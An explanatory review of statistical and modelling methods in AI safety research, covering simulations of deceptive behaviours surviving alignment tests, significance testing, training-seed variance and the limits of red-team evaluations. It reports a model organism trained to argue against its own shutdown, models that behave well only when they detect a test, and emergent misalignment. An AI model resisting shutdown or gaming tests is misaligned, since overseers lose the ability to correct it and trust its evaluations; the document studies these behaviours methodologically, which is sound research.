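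Tomašev and colleagues test how sensitive their results are to several settings by varying α together with λ, with the strength of social influence, and with w_learn. They also vary the size of sudden shocks to the environment and count the steps until average utility returns to 90% of its pre-shock level. Recovery is much slower when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1, which represents an influential assistant that is slow to learn that its user has changed. If the assistant learns quickly, most of the delay disappears.

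One of these experiments is less worrying than its description suggests. Tomašev and colleagues apply a very large shock at step 30 of a 150-step run and report that a population with α = 0.5 becomes trapped in a persistent state of poor adaptation. But they prove that in their basic model the effects of any shock eventually die away. With the default learning rates, recovery is so slow that more than a third of the initial gap would remain when the run ended. A longer run would have shown the population continuing to recover. The "lock-in" is therefore a long delay, unless the environment keeps changing too fast for people to catch up.

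They also compare the simulated recovery times with times derived from the equations and find that the two correspond. They call the simulated times "empirical", but both sets of times come from the same model, so the comparison is verification, like Eicher's check of his starting population.

The sweep over α and λ supports Tomašev and colleagues' modest claim that a model like theirs, which takes little compute, is a useful precursor to simulations whose agents are language models, because it shows which settings are likely to cause trouble. Using the model to rule settings out is less safe, because an effect that the equations leave out, such as people turning against an assistant that pushes them too hard, would not appear at any setting. Tomašev and colleagues list such backfire effects among the limitations. They also acknowledge that the model treats every change in the environment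 as one that people should follow, when clinging to old values could protect a society against an erosion of human rights.

### A decay term in an economic model

Sometimes a single term in an equation settles the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work and people have too little time to check it. Alignment in their model is a quantity τ between 0 and 1, and it changes over time as follows:

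change in τ = safety effort + inherited alignment − η × Δm

Safety effort depends on how much skilled human time goes into it. Inherited alignment comes from training on human data. Δm is the "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people have the resources to verify, and η is the rate at which alignment decays per unit of that gap.

From this they conclude that alignment needs continual maintenance. With a fixed amount of oversight effort, alignment holds up while the gap is small and decays once the gap passes a certain size. But that threshold is the point at which the last term outweighs the others. If η were zero, the gap could grow forever without any decay. The conclusion that alignment decays as agents outgrow human checking therefore restates an assumption, which the equation expresses as a minus sign.

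They justify the term by arguing that an agent can't be corrected if nobody can check its work, so it may come to optimise whatever its metrics reward. This is plausible, but an agent whose parameters stay fixed may behave the same way next year whether or not anyone checks it. Alignment would then decline only when someone retrained the agent, and would depend on the number of retraining rounds rather than the gap. De la Fuente and Conmy did find that further training on harmless data weakened a model's good behaviour, but their experiment did not vary how much of the model's work people could verify, so it can't serve as evidence for η.

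Similarly, when Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, they multiply η by a penalty that they assume is much larger than 1, reasoning that two similar systems will share blind spots. Alignment then collapses quickly in their model, but this result depends on a penalty that nobody has yet measured. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many a similar model and a human expert each miss.

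### Calibration and model discrepancy

The obvious remedy is to replace assumed numbers with measured ones. The standard account of how to do this is *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan. In simplified form, their starting point is:

observation = simulation(inputs, parameters) + model discrepancy + noise

Inputs are conditions that the researcher knows, such as the number of times a company has retrained its model. Parameters are fixed quantities that the researcher has to estimate, such as ρ. Noise is random error in the measurements. Model discrepancy is the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters and perfect measurements, because the simulation leaves something out or gets it wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the parameters and the discrepancy together and give a range of uncertainty for each.

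Many researchers omit the discrepancy term and simply choose the parameters that fit best. The commuter with the spreadsheet shows the problem with this. If her route is 10 kilometres, she averages 30 kilometres an hour including stops, and she then spends 5 minutes looking for a parking space, the trip takes 25 minutes. Her spreadsheet has no entry for parking, so if she adjusts the speed until the prediction matches, she gets 24 kilometres an hour. The spreadsheet will then predict her commute correctly, but for a 40-kilometre trip with the same parking problem, it will predict 100 minutes when the true figure is 85. She would also conclude from it that only a faster road would save time, when a reserved parking space would save her 5 minutes every day.

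An AI simulation can fail in the same way. Suppose auditors examined a company's models over several years and found that the share of behaviours that look good but do harm had risen from 17% to 20%. Eicher's Level 0 simulation with ρ = 0.5 would fit this well, because its share starts at 16.7% and ends at about 20%. So would a rival simulation with no selection, in which each round of retraining accidentally spoils a few behaviours. The two simulations imply different remedies, because a better test reduces the problem in Eicher's but changes nothing in the rival unless the company also retrains less or differently.

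More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two simulations, because both predict a gentle rise. The auditors would need observations that neither simulation had used, preferably from conditions in which their predictions differ. They could calibrate both on the years before the company improved its test, then compare the predictions with what happened afterwards. Validation needs held-out data because a simulation with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record its author has already seen, and Eicher's Level 4 has more than a dozen adjustable settings.

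Estimating the discrepancy doesn't remove this problem. If the commuter had added a discrepancy term, she could not have known from her data whether to attribute the missing 5 minutes to the speed or to the discrepancy, because she had driven only one distance. She would need trips of different lengths, or outside knowledge such as a speedometer reading. An AI developer likewise needs data from varied conditions or direct measurements of the parameters.

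### Estimating ρ from real data

Eicher's ρ is a good candidate for direct measurement, although nobody can observe a "belief" in his sense. A researcher would have to substitute something observable, such as types of behaviour (flattering the user, inventing sources, refusing harmless requests, deleting files without asking). Each type would need two scores, one for how good the behaviour looks on alignment tests before release and one for how much good or harm it does in use. The correlation between the two scores across types would estimate ρ.

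Some of this data already exists inside AI companies. Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour, which pairs a measurement before release with one after it. These rates don't measure harm, so a researcher would still have to judge how harmful each kind of misbehaviour is. Reasonable people would differ about this, so it would be sensible to repeat the estimate with several sets of judgements.

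A useful estimate would not need enormous amounts of data. With 54 types of behaviour and a measured correlation of 0.68, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. Here is what that range means for Eicher's basic simulation. The final figures come from a rough calculation, which assumes that selection raises the average test signal by 0.4 and leaves the spread of beliefs unchanged:

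| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share at the start | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Deceptive share at the end | about 20% | about 11% |
| Average true value at the end | about 0.20 | about 0.32 |

The calculation agrees with Eicher's own runs at ρ = 0.5, where the final share was 19.0% to 21.4%.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the context of use. It is narrow enough to support the claim that some deceptive beliefs survive testing, and for a company that wants to know whether a better test would help, because in each case the answer is the same at both ends. But if a regulator had set a limit of 15%, the simulated population would fail at one end and pass at the other, and the simulation couldn't show whether it met the limit until someone had measured ρ more precisely.

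This is a small sensitivity analysis, which means changing a simulation's inputs to see how much the output moves. It can show which measurements matter. In Eicher's basic simulation, changing β fifteenfold moves the final share by less than 3 percentage points, so a researcher should spend the budget on measuring ρ. In Tomašev and colleagues' model with steady drift, the extra lag that an assistant causes depends on the ratio of α to λ, so an experimenter could start by measuring that ratio. They cite experiments that bear on α, including one in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That experiment measured how far an AI can move people towards a new view, so calibrating α would take a different experiment that measures how far an assistant holds people to their old views.

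Several things could bias an estimate of ρ. Errors in either measurement make the correlation look weaker than it is. If each measurement were 80% reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.64. Companies also don't release models that do badly on their tests, so the data would leave out many of the worst behaviours, which usually weakens the correlation further. The bias could go the other way if companies train future models to pass the same tests. Scores would then rise without the behaviour improving, and a ρ estimated from earlier models would be too high for the new ones.

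The correlation ρ can also be high for a test that is right about hundreds of everyday behaviours but useless for the few that could cause a disaster. The 2008 diabetes simulator had a similar fault with low blood glucose. A developer who cares about rare disasters would have to estimate ρ separately for the most harmful behaviours, where there is much less data.

### What an uncalibrated model can show

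Nobody has yet done this work for Eicher's model or the value lock-in model, so it is unclear what either is worth in the meantime. Philosophers and scientists have debated this question in other fields for decades.

The biologist Richard Levins defended simple models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought that no model of a complicated population could be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so every useful one contains falsehoods. His solution, which he summarised as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", was to build several models of the same problem with different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

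The philosopher Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) describes how researchers can look for a result that many models share and for the common structure that produces it. They can then conclude that if a real system has this structure, and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. Determining whether the system has the structure requires evidence from the world.

Eicher's five levels are a partial exercise of this kind. ρ remains important under several changes to the simulation, which suggests its importance isn't an artifact of the bell curve at Level 0. But the levels aren't independent in Levins's sense, because they all assume that harm has no effect of its own on whether a model reproduces. That assumption may well be false. Real companies withdraw models that embarrass them and customers leave, so a harmful belief can make a model less likely to reproduce even when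 the belief passes every test. Eicher suggests adding such penalties in future work. Until someone does, agreement between the levels can't show whether ρ would still matter with those penalties included.

The extensions of the value lock-in model have the same limitation. Tomašev and colleagues add influential individuals, assistants that filter what their users see, and environments that respond to people's values. In each case the assistant's influence still moves the user towards an outdated picture or a fixed set of values. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made a general version of this objection against Levins in 1993. They argued that if every model in a set is false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence of anything except what they have in common.

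The most influential statement of the sceptical side is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz. They wrote about models of groundwater and similar systems, which governments used to decide such things as where to bury nuclear waste. By "verification" they meant proof that a model is true, a much stronger demand than checking a program's arithmetic. They argued that such proof is impossible for natural systems, because unknown outside factors can always affect them and because different models can produce the same output. Predictions that match observations give a model only partial support. They thought the main value of models was heuristic, in helping researchers question their assumptions and decide what to study next.

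Eicher's simulation and the value lock-in model have no support of their own yet by this standard, because nobody has compared either model's predictions with observations. This is compatible with what Levins and Weisberg claimed, because Weisberg's conditional is about what would happen if a structure were present, while Oreskes and her colleagues asked whether anyone can know that it is present.

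An uncalibrated model can refute a claim that one thing must follow from another, because one coherent counterexample is enough, even with invented numbers. Suppose a company argues that its models must be getting safer because their alignment scores rise every year. Eicher's Level 3 is a counterexample, since it describes a population whose scores rise by more than a third while its effects on the world don't improve. The company could respond that its own tests track real harm much better than Eicher's do, but that would be a claim about ρ, and the company would need data to support it.

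Such models can also reveal assumptions that their authors hadn't meant to rely on. Tomašev and colleagues found that, when everyone faces the same environment, social influence has no effect on how well the average person keeps up with it. They trace this result to a simplification in their basic model, in which people can only average their values with their neighbours', so nobody who adapts early can lead the others. They warn that a model which ignores the richness of real social life may lead to wrong conclusions. The same assumption would have been much harder to notice in a purely verbal argument about AI and social change.

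## How many runs are needed, and what a significance test on them shows

Rule-based simulations take so little computing that a researcher can repeat them thousands of times. Researchers often compare two settings of such a simulation with a significance test, which gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two settings had the same effect. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. This convention suits experiments that are slow and expensive to repeat, but it works badly for simulations that are so easy to rerun.

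### Why p-values mislead in simulation

In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, a commentary published online in *Oikos* in 2013, White, Rassweiler and colleagues raise two objections to these tests. The first is that the researcher chooses the number of runs, and with enough runs any difference becomes significant.

Suppose the results of a simulation vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.075, which is what Eicher reports for the final share of deceptive beliefs at one of his settings. Two settings have averages that differ by 0.01, or one percentage point. With n runs of each, the standard error of that difference is 0.075 × √(2/n):

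| Runs of each setting | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.0047 | 2.1 | 0.035 |
| 5,000 | 0.0015 | 6.7 | about 3 in 100 billion |

The difference is one percentage point in every row. Whether a difference that size matters depends on what effects the beliefs have, which the p-value doesn't measure.

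The second objection is that the researcher usually already knows that the settings differ, because she programmed them differently. She is then testing a hypothesis she knows to be false, so a non-significant result shows only that she made too few runs.

White and colleagues illustrate both points with a simulation of a rocky reef, where lobsters eat sea urchins and sea urchins eat seaweed. The modellers wanted to know whether it mattered which of three standard equations described the lobsters' feeding. They ran the simulation 8,000 times with each equation and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. They disregarded it because the sample was so large, at about 24,000 runs, and judged by eye that the choice of equation made little difference. White and colleagues agree that the p-value was worthless, but they would have preferred a measurement to a visual impression. They recommend deciding beforehand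 how large a difference would matter and then reporting the size of the difference found.

They accept some of the statistics that come with significance tests. Analysis of variance, for example, can show which input accounts for most of the variation in the output, provided the researcher ignores the p-values. They also accept significance tests in simulations of data collection, such as those used to work out how many samples a field study will need.

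The second objection has exceptions. A setting can have exactly zero effect on an average, as social influence does in Tomašev and colleagues' model when everyone shares one environment. An author who knows that two settings give different results may also not know which result will be higher, especially in a complicated program. A very small p-value settles which is higher, but a confidence interval would do that too and would also show how large the difference is.

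The average across runs can be a poor summary of the results. In *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, Troitzsch argues that social science researchers should describe the whole distribution of outcomes, because nonlinear simulations often produce distributions far from a bell curve. If half the runs of an AI simulation ended with no deceptive models and the other half with only deceptive models, the average share of deceptive models would be 50%, even though no run ended near that figure.

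### Choosing the number of runs

The Monte Carlo standard error is the uncertainty in a simulated average due to the finite number of runs. If the results of n independent runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n, so halving it requires four times as many runs.

She can use the same formula to choose n. Suppose 20 trial runs give an average deceptive share of 17% with a standard deviation of 0.075, and the decision depends on whether the share is above 15%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, so to tell 17% from 15% she needs a standard error of about 0.01. That requires n = (0.075/0.01)², or about 56 runs. If the trial average had been 15.5%, she would have needed a standard error of 0.0025 and 900 runs.

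More runs eventually stop being useful, even if they take almost no computing time. If the simulation's inputs haven't been measured well enough to tell whether the output should be 12% or 18%, computing it to a tenth of a point is pointless. Estimating the difference between two settings takes about twice as many runs of each as estimating one setting alone to the same precision. Using the same random seeds for both can reduce that number, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel.

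*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is a good example of reporting this error. The paper uses simulated data to check how often standard confidence intervals contain the true value. The experiment generated 80,000 artificial sets of test results and was repeated five times with new seeds, giving standard errors of about 0.001 or less. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, a shortfall about 25 times the standard error.

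Rules of thumb are less reliable than this calculation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests at least 10 seeds and preferably 30. Each run gives only one estimate of the extreme, so the guide suggests substantially more seeds for studying extreme outcomes, as safety researchers often do.

### Eicher's 18 tests

In the last level of his simulation, Eicher compares six altered scenarios with a baseline on three measures: the population's "fitness" (its score on the alignment test), true value and deceptive share. That makes 18 comparisons, with about 50 runs per scenario.

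The program compares two scenarios with a permutation test. It pools their runs, shuffles the scenario labels 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. This is a sensible choice because the test doesn't assume the results follow a bell curve.

Running 18 tests creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If none of the scenarios had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Eicher applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the results a researcher declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and, in the simple case, multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. When testers got better at recognising harmful beliefs, the p-value for true value was 0.026 before correction.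 It seems to have ranked eighth, since 0.026 × 18/8 gives the 0.059 that Eicher reports and calls borderline.

All of White and colleagues' objections apply here. The correction protects against declaring an effect where none exists, but each scenario is a different program from the baseline, so an effect of exactly zero was already unlikely. The borderline result comes from Eicher stopping at about 50 runs. With 200 runs and the same difference, the uncorrected p-value would have been about 1 in 100,000.

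Eicher also misstates one of his results in his conclusion. He describes the combined scenario, which has better testers, adaptive questions and mutation, as the only one with statistically significant improvements in fitness, deceptive share and true value, all with corrected p-values below 0.001. His results section supports this for deceptive share and true value, but fitness fell slightly, by 0.006, with a corrected p-value of 0.554. In the abstract and discussion, he correctly describes the result as a reduction in deception that maintains fitness.

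A p-value of 0.554 doesn't by itself show that fitness was maintained, because a study with too few runs could produce the same value. The correction can only raise a p-value, so the uncorrected value was at most 0.554, and the difference of 0.006 is at least about 0.6 standard errors. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.01, which makes the 95% interval no wider than about −0.026 to +0.014. Other scenarios changed fitness by 0.10 to 0.15, so it is fair to say that fitness was maintained, and the interval is much better evidence for this than the p-value.

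The small p-values mean that anyone who reruns the combined scenario with new seeds will almost certainly see true value rise and the deceptive share fall again. But the p-values would be just as small if real testers never improved in the way the program assumes.

### One trained network is one observation

White and colleagues' objections are weaker when a simulation contains a trained network. Training costs too much for researchers to reach significance simply by doing 5,000 runs, and they often don't know in advance whether two training recipes will lead to different behaviour. A significance test can then be informative, if the researcher counts her observations correctly.

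In the engineering guide's example from computer networking, a simulation sends a million packets through one randomly generated network, using one seed. This gives one independent observation, measured a million times. Treating the packets as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. The correct unit of analysis is whatever the experiment redraws independently each time.

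*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models with emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The models were trained on medical, financial and sports data, and each gave eight replies to each of 168 prompts. The financial model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time (464 of 1,344) and the medical model 26.8% (360 of 1,344). If all 1,344 replies from each model were independent, the gap would be more than four standard errors. If each model always answered a given prompt the same way, the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors (slightly more with a prompt-by-prompt comparison). Both calculations compare two particular models. With only one training run on each dataset, the study can't show whether financial data generally cause more misalignment than medical data.

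How much can retraining change a result? Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator 25 times with the same recipe and drew ten sets of images from each network. They scored every set with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.438 between networks but only 0.137 between sets from the same network. The uncertainty in an average over k networks with m sets each is then roughly

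√(0.438²/k + 0.137²/(k × m))

Ten sets from one network give a figure of 0.44, while the same number of scores, taken as one set from each of ten networks, gives 0.15. Sampling more from one network can't bring the figure below 0.438. Larger models didn't remove the problem either, since the spread stayed between 1% and 2% of the average score at every size Dufour and colleagues tried.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared language-model fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. Differences between runs caused about twice as much variance as the choice of test questions, which is the only source of variance that most error bars include.

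The share of variance that comes from the training seed can differ even within one study. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measured how often image generators produce unsafe images, using five training seeds and five generation seeds for each condition. The training seed explained 6% of the variance in the results when 1.21% of the training images were unsafe, and 55% when none were. For the condition with no unsafe training images, the study gives a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.8%, which is the width expected if all 25 measurements were independent. An interval based on the five training runs would be about two and a half times as wide, from roughly 15% to 20%. That is still below the other condition's rate of about 22%, so the study's conclusion holds, but it might not if the effect were smaller.

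What counts as one observation depends on the conclusion:

| The conclusion is about | One observation is | These add much less |
|---|---|---|
| One finished model in varied use | One independently drawn situation | Repeated replies to the same prompt |
| A training recipe | One training run | Replies or saved checkpoints from the same run |
| Language models in general | One model family | Other sizes and versions in that family |

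*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows the second row. Its unit is a training run from one seed, and it treats the checkpoints saved during a run as repeated measurements of that run.

### How many training seeds

This problem appeared early in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results looked like those of two different algorithms. A researcher comparing two algorithms with five runs each could therefore mistake differences between seeds for an improvement.

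Studies vary in how carefully they handle repeated training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers didn't discuss multiple runs, and only 22 analysed the variance between them. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), by contrast, trained two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds to compare them in pairs and separate the effects of the seed, the map and chance during testing.

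With very few runs, the usual rule of two standard errors gives too narrow an interval, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. With the standard correction, Student's t, a 95% interval for the average extends 9 standard deviations each way with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. A single run gives no interval. A permutation test like Eicher's has a similar limit. With three runs of each recipe, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, however different the recipes are.

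These warnings are realistic. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied models that train on their own answers. One method, which uses majority votes among a model's answers, raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points with the first seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the next two. The study reports this spread without a pooled p-value, on the ground that three seeds are too few to pool. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), only one of three retrained detectors met all the criteria the researchers had declared for a replication, although several predictions held in all three.

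*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that one seed is enough when the variation inside a trial shows that the result must be stable. It includes the speed of a system as an example but excludes a two-point gain in accuracy from training. The exclusion matters because stability inside a trial is poor evidence about training. In Dufour and colleagues' experiment, each network gave very consistent scores, but the scores differed between networks.

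### Prompts that resemble each other

To draw a conclusion about one finished model, a researcher needs to test it in many situations, but test questions often come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard treatment of this problem. Its clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is positive when a model tends to do well on both or badly on both. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

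Asking the same questions repeatedly makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited answers reduce it by only two-thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from which questions are on the test.

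Miller also shows how to plan a comparison of two models. He calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time. This assumes that the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 1/9 across questions. He derives that variance from scores with a correlation of 0.5, but such scores would give a variance of 1/12, which requires only 727 questions. Several hundred to a thousand questions is still a useful guide, and many sets of staged scenarios are smaller than that.

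When groups are of equal size, there is a simple formula for the loss. If each group has m trials, and r is the correlation between trials in the same group, the variance is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is the number of runs divided by the number of independent runs that would give the same information. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep notes for themselves, ran five models on each of nine seeds. The seed determined the topic and the error planted in the notes, and results with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. This made the design effect 3.75, so the 45 runs gave only as much information as 12 independent runs. The study concludes that more seeds and fewer models would have been a better use of its budget.

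*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on maths problems made by changing the details of a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score about half the time. Staged scenarios could have the same weakness if a researcher writes ten stories and generates a hundred versions of each by changing names and job titles. The correlation is sometimes lower, though. Qiu found a typical value of 0.034 between coding tasks from the same software project, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random increased the standard deviation by only about a quarter.

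Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a test has very few groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from those few groups. With the 10 templates, a clustered method's intervals still missed the true score 15% of the time. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on other problems and widens the interval accordingly. This restored coverage to 93–98% for ordinary scores, but it failed when the score was whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. For small grouped tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

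### Failures that never occurred

The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate gives zero when there are no failures, wrongly implying that the tester is certain of the rate. If a model behaves well in all of 20 trials, the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, both give an upper limit of 16% on the failure rate.

There is an easy way to derive such a limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

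(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind it, that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk, to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

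To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, or about 47 million if there is a single failure. The system must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were one in 20 million, it would complete 30 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

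Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. She asks how well a clean result, meaning no observed harms, on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark) distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would pass 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77%, so passing is weak evidence that a model has the lower rate. Kaur argues that benchmarks are still useful for common harms, for which they are large enough. For distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed harm would be.

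For rare harms, Kaur suggests better tests instead of more trials. Suppose a team of attackers could get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. These percentages are illustrative, and someone would have to measure the real ones on models known to be dangerous or safe. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds is useless for telling them apart, even if it nearly always succeeds.

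### When the 3/n limit fails

The limit assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester collects 30 replies to each of 100 scenarios, and whether a failure occurs depends entirely on the scenario, the limit is 3%, not 0.1%. This can make published zeros hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic had counted tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can simply be used as n in the formula.

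The trials also have to represent the situations in which people will use the system. Thirty million English conversations without a failure don't put an upper bound on the failure rate in Korean. If the test leaves out a kind of request that people will make, the upper bound on the failure rate for that kind is still 100%, however many trials are run.

If the scorer detects only 60% of failures, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. A tester can estimate the detection rate by planting known failures among the replies. Checking several kinds of failure at once also raises the limit, for the same reason that Eicher had to correct his p-values. To be 95% confident that the limits for 20 kinds of failure all hold, a tester needs to use about 6/n for each.

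A developer who finds a failure, patches the model and tests again can't report only the final clean test, because that would be selective reporting. If the patches did nothing and the true failure rate stayed at 1%, five rounds of 299 trials would have a 22% chance of including at least one round with no failures.

Testers who have already found some failures also need to ask how likely the next user is to meet a kind of failure that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on this probability that remains valid even if testers check it continuously and stop whenever they like. The study drew 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the limit with the true probability, calculated from the whole collection. This is a good check of the mathematics,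 but the random draws guaranteed the two conditions that a developer can't take for granted before release, that each session is independent and that the collection matches real use.

A model that recognises tests could violate both conditions. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, the outcomes of all 30 million trials depend on that one policy, and none of them represents how the model behaves when it detects no test.

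## Small trained networks and whether their results hold in large ones

A researcher who trains a small network chooses the training examples and doesn't have to write rules for the network's behaviour as Eicher did. But she then has no rules to check by hand, so she needs further experiments to find out why the network behaves as it does.

A small network still differs from a commercial model in its size, the range of its training and the way its developer trained it. Companies first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it, usually with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) followed by reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy used only supervised fine-tuning, on 150 maths word problems, to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to box its answers. The model's developer had already trained it in the ordinary way, but De la Fuente and Conmy added a single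 habit in isolation, whereas a company trains many together, and some may conflict.

### Faults that researchers install

Model organisms have all these limits and one more, which is that researchers put the fault in them. In one experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter model to argue against its own shutdown. The training data came from GPT-4.1, which answered 454 questions, three times each, in the voice of an assistant that values its continued operation. They then tested the small model in 36 conversations of up to eight turns, with one AI model playing the user and scoring the transcripts from 1 to 10. In one conversation, the small model was a university help-desk assistant, and the user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. It kept recommending that the university leave it running, and the transcript scored 8.

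Researchers can use an installed fault like this to check their tests and treatments, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces such a fault, because they put it there deliberately. A fault that arose by accident might also look different. The instructions to GPT-4.1 included admitting the assistant's conflict of interest and accepting that people have the final say. A model that came to resist shutdown as a side effect of other training might do neither, so a test that catches the model organism could miss it.

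Tests of treatments have a similar problem. Further training on harmless data can weaken or remove a behaviour that researchers trained in, as happened to the 32-billion-parameter model that lost most of its improvement. If any extra training would remove an installed fault, its removal after a treatment is weak evidence that the treatment itself works. A researcher can check this by giving another copy of the model organism the same amount of unrelated training.

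### The boxed answers and the irrelevant sentence

The boxing experiment shows how hard it is to establish a mechanism even in a small model. These are the results for several versions of the training data:

| What each training answer contained | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| A worked solution with a boxed result | 10.3% |
| The same, plus a sentence chosen to be inert | 21.5% to 24.7% |
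| The same, plus "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| The same, plus "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| The same, plus a statement of the boxing rule | 94.5% |
| The rule and the solution, with no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

The main figures, which are averages over three training seeds, seem to support the simple explanation that the model learns to state the rule and then acts consistently with what it has just written. De la Fuente and Conmy found more evidence for this when they wrote the rule at the start of the model's answer, which made the model more likely to box the result. The habit also spread when they placed the rule at different points in the training answers, so it didn't depend on the rule coming first.

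But the rule can't be the whole explanation. It raised the rate by 84 percentage points, and a sentence that never mentions boxes raised it by 52, to 62.5%. If that sentence is the right comparison, the content of the rule accounts for only 38% of the total effect. If the right comparison is the weakest irrelevant sentence, it accounts for 87%. An experimenter who had tried only one irrelevant sentence would have reported a precise answer without knowing how much it depended on the sentence she chose.

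The practical finding that stating the rule spreads the habit still holds, but the explanation for it does not. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the 62.5% sentence may encourage the model to treat every request as a problem with a formatted answer. A larger model might be better at telling gift advice from algebra, which would shrink that part of the effect. If the effect instead comes from consistency with a stated rule, it might be stronger in a larger model. The results at 4 billion parameters don't show which prediction is right.

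### Which lessons reached 32 billion parameters

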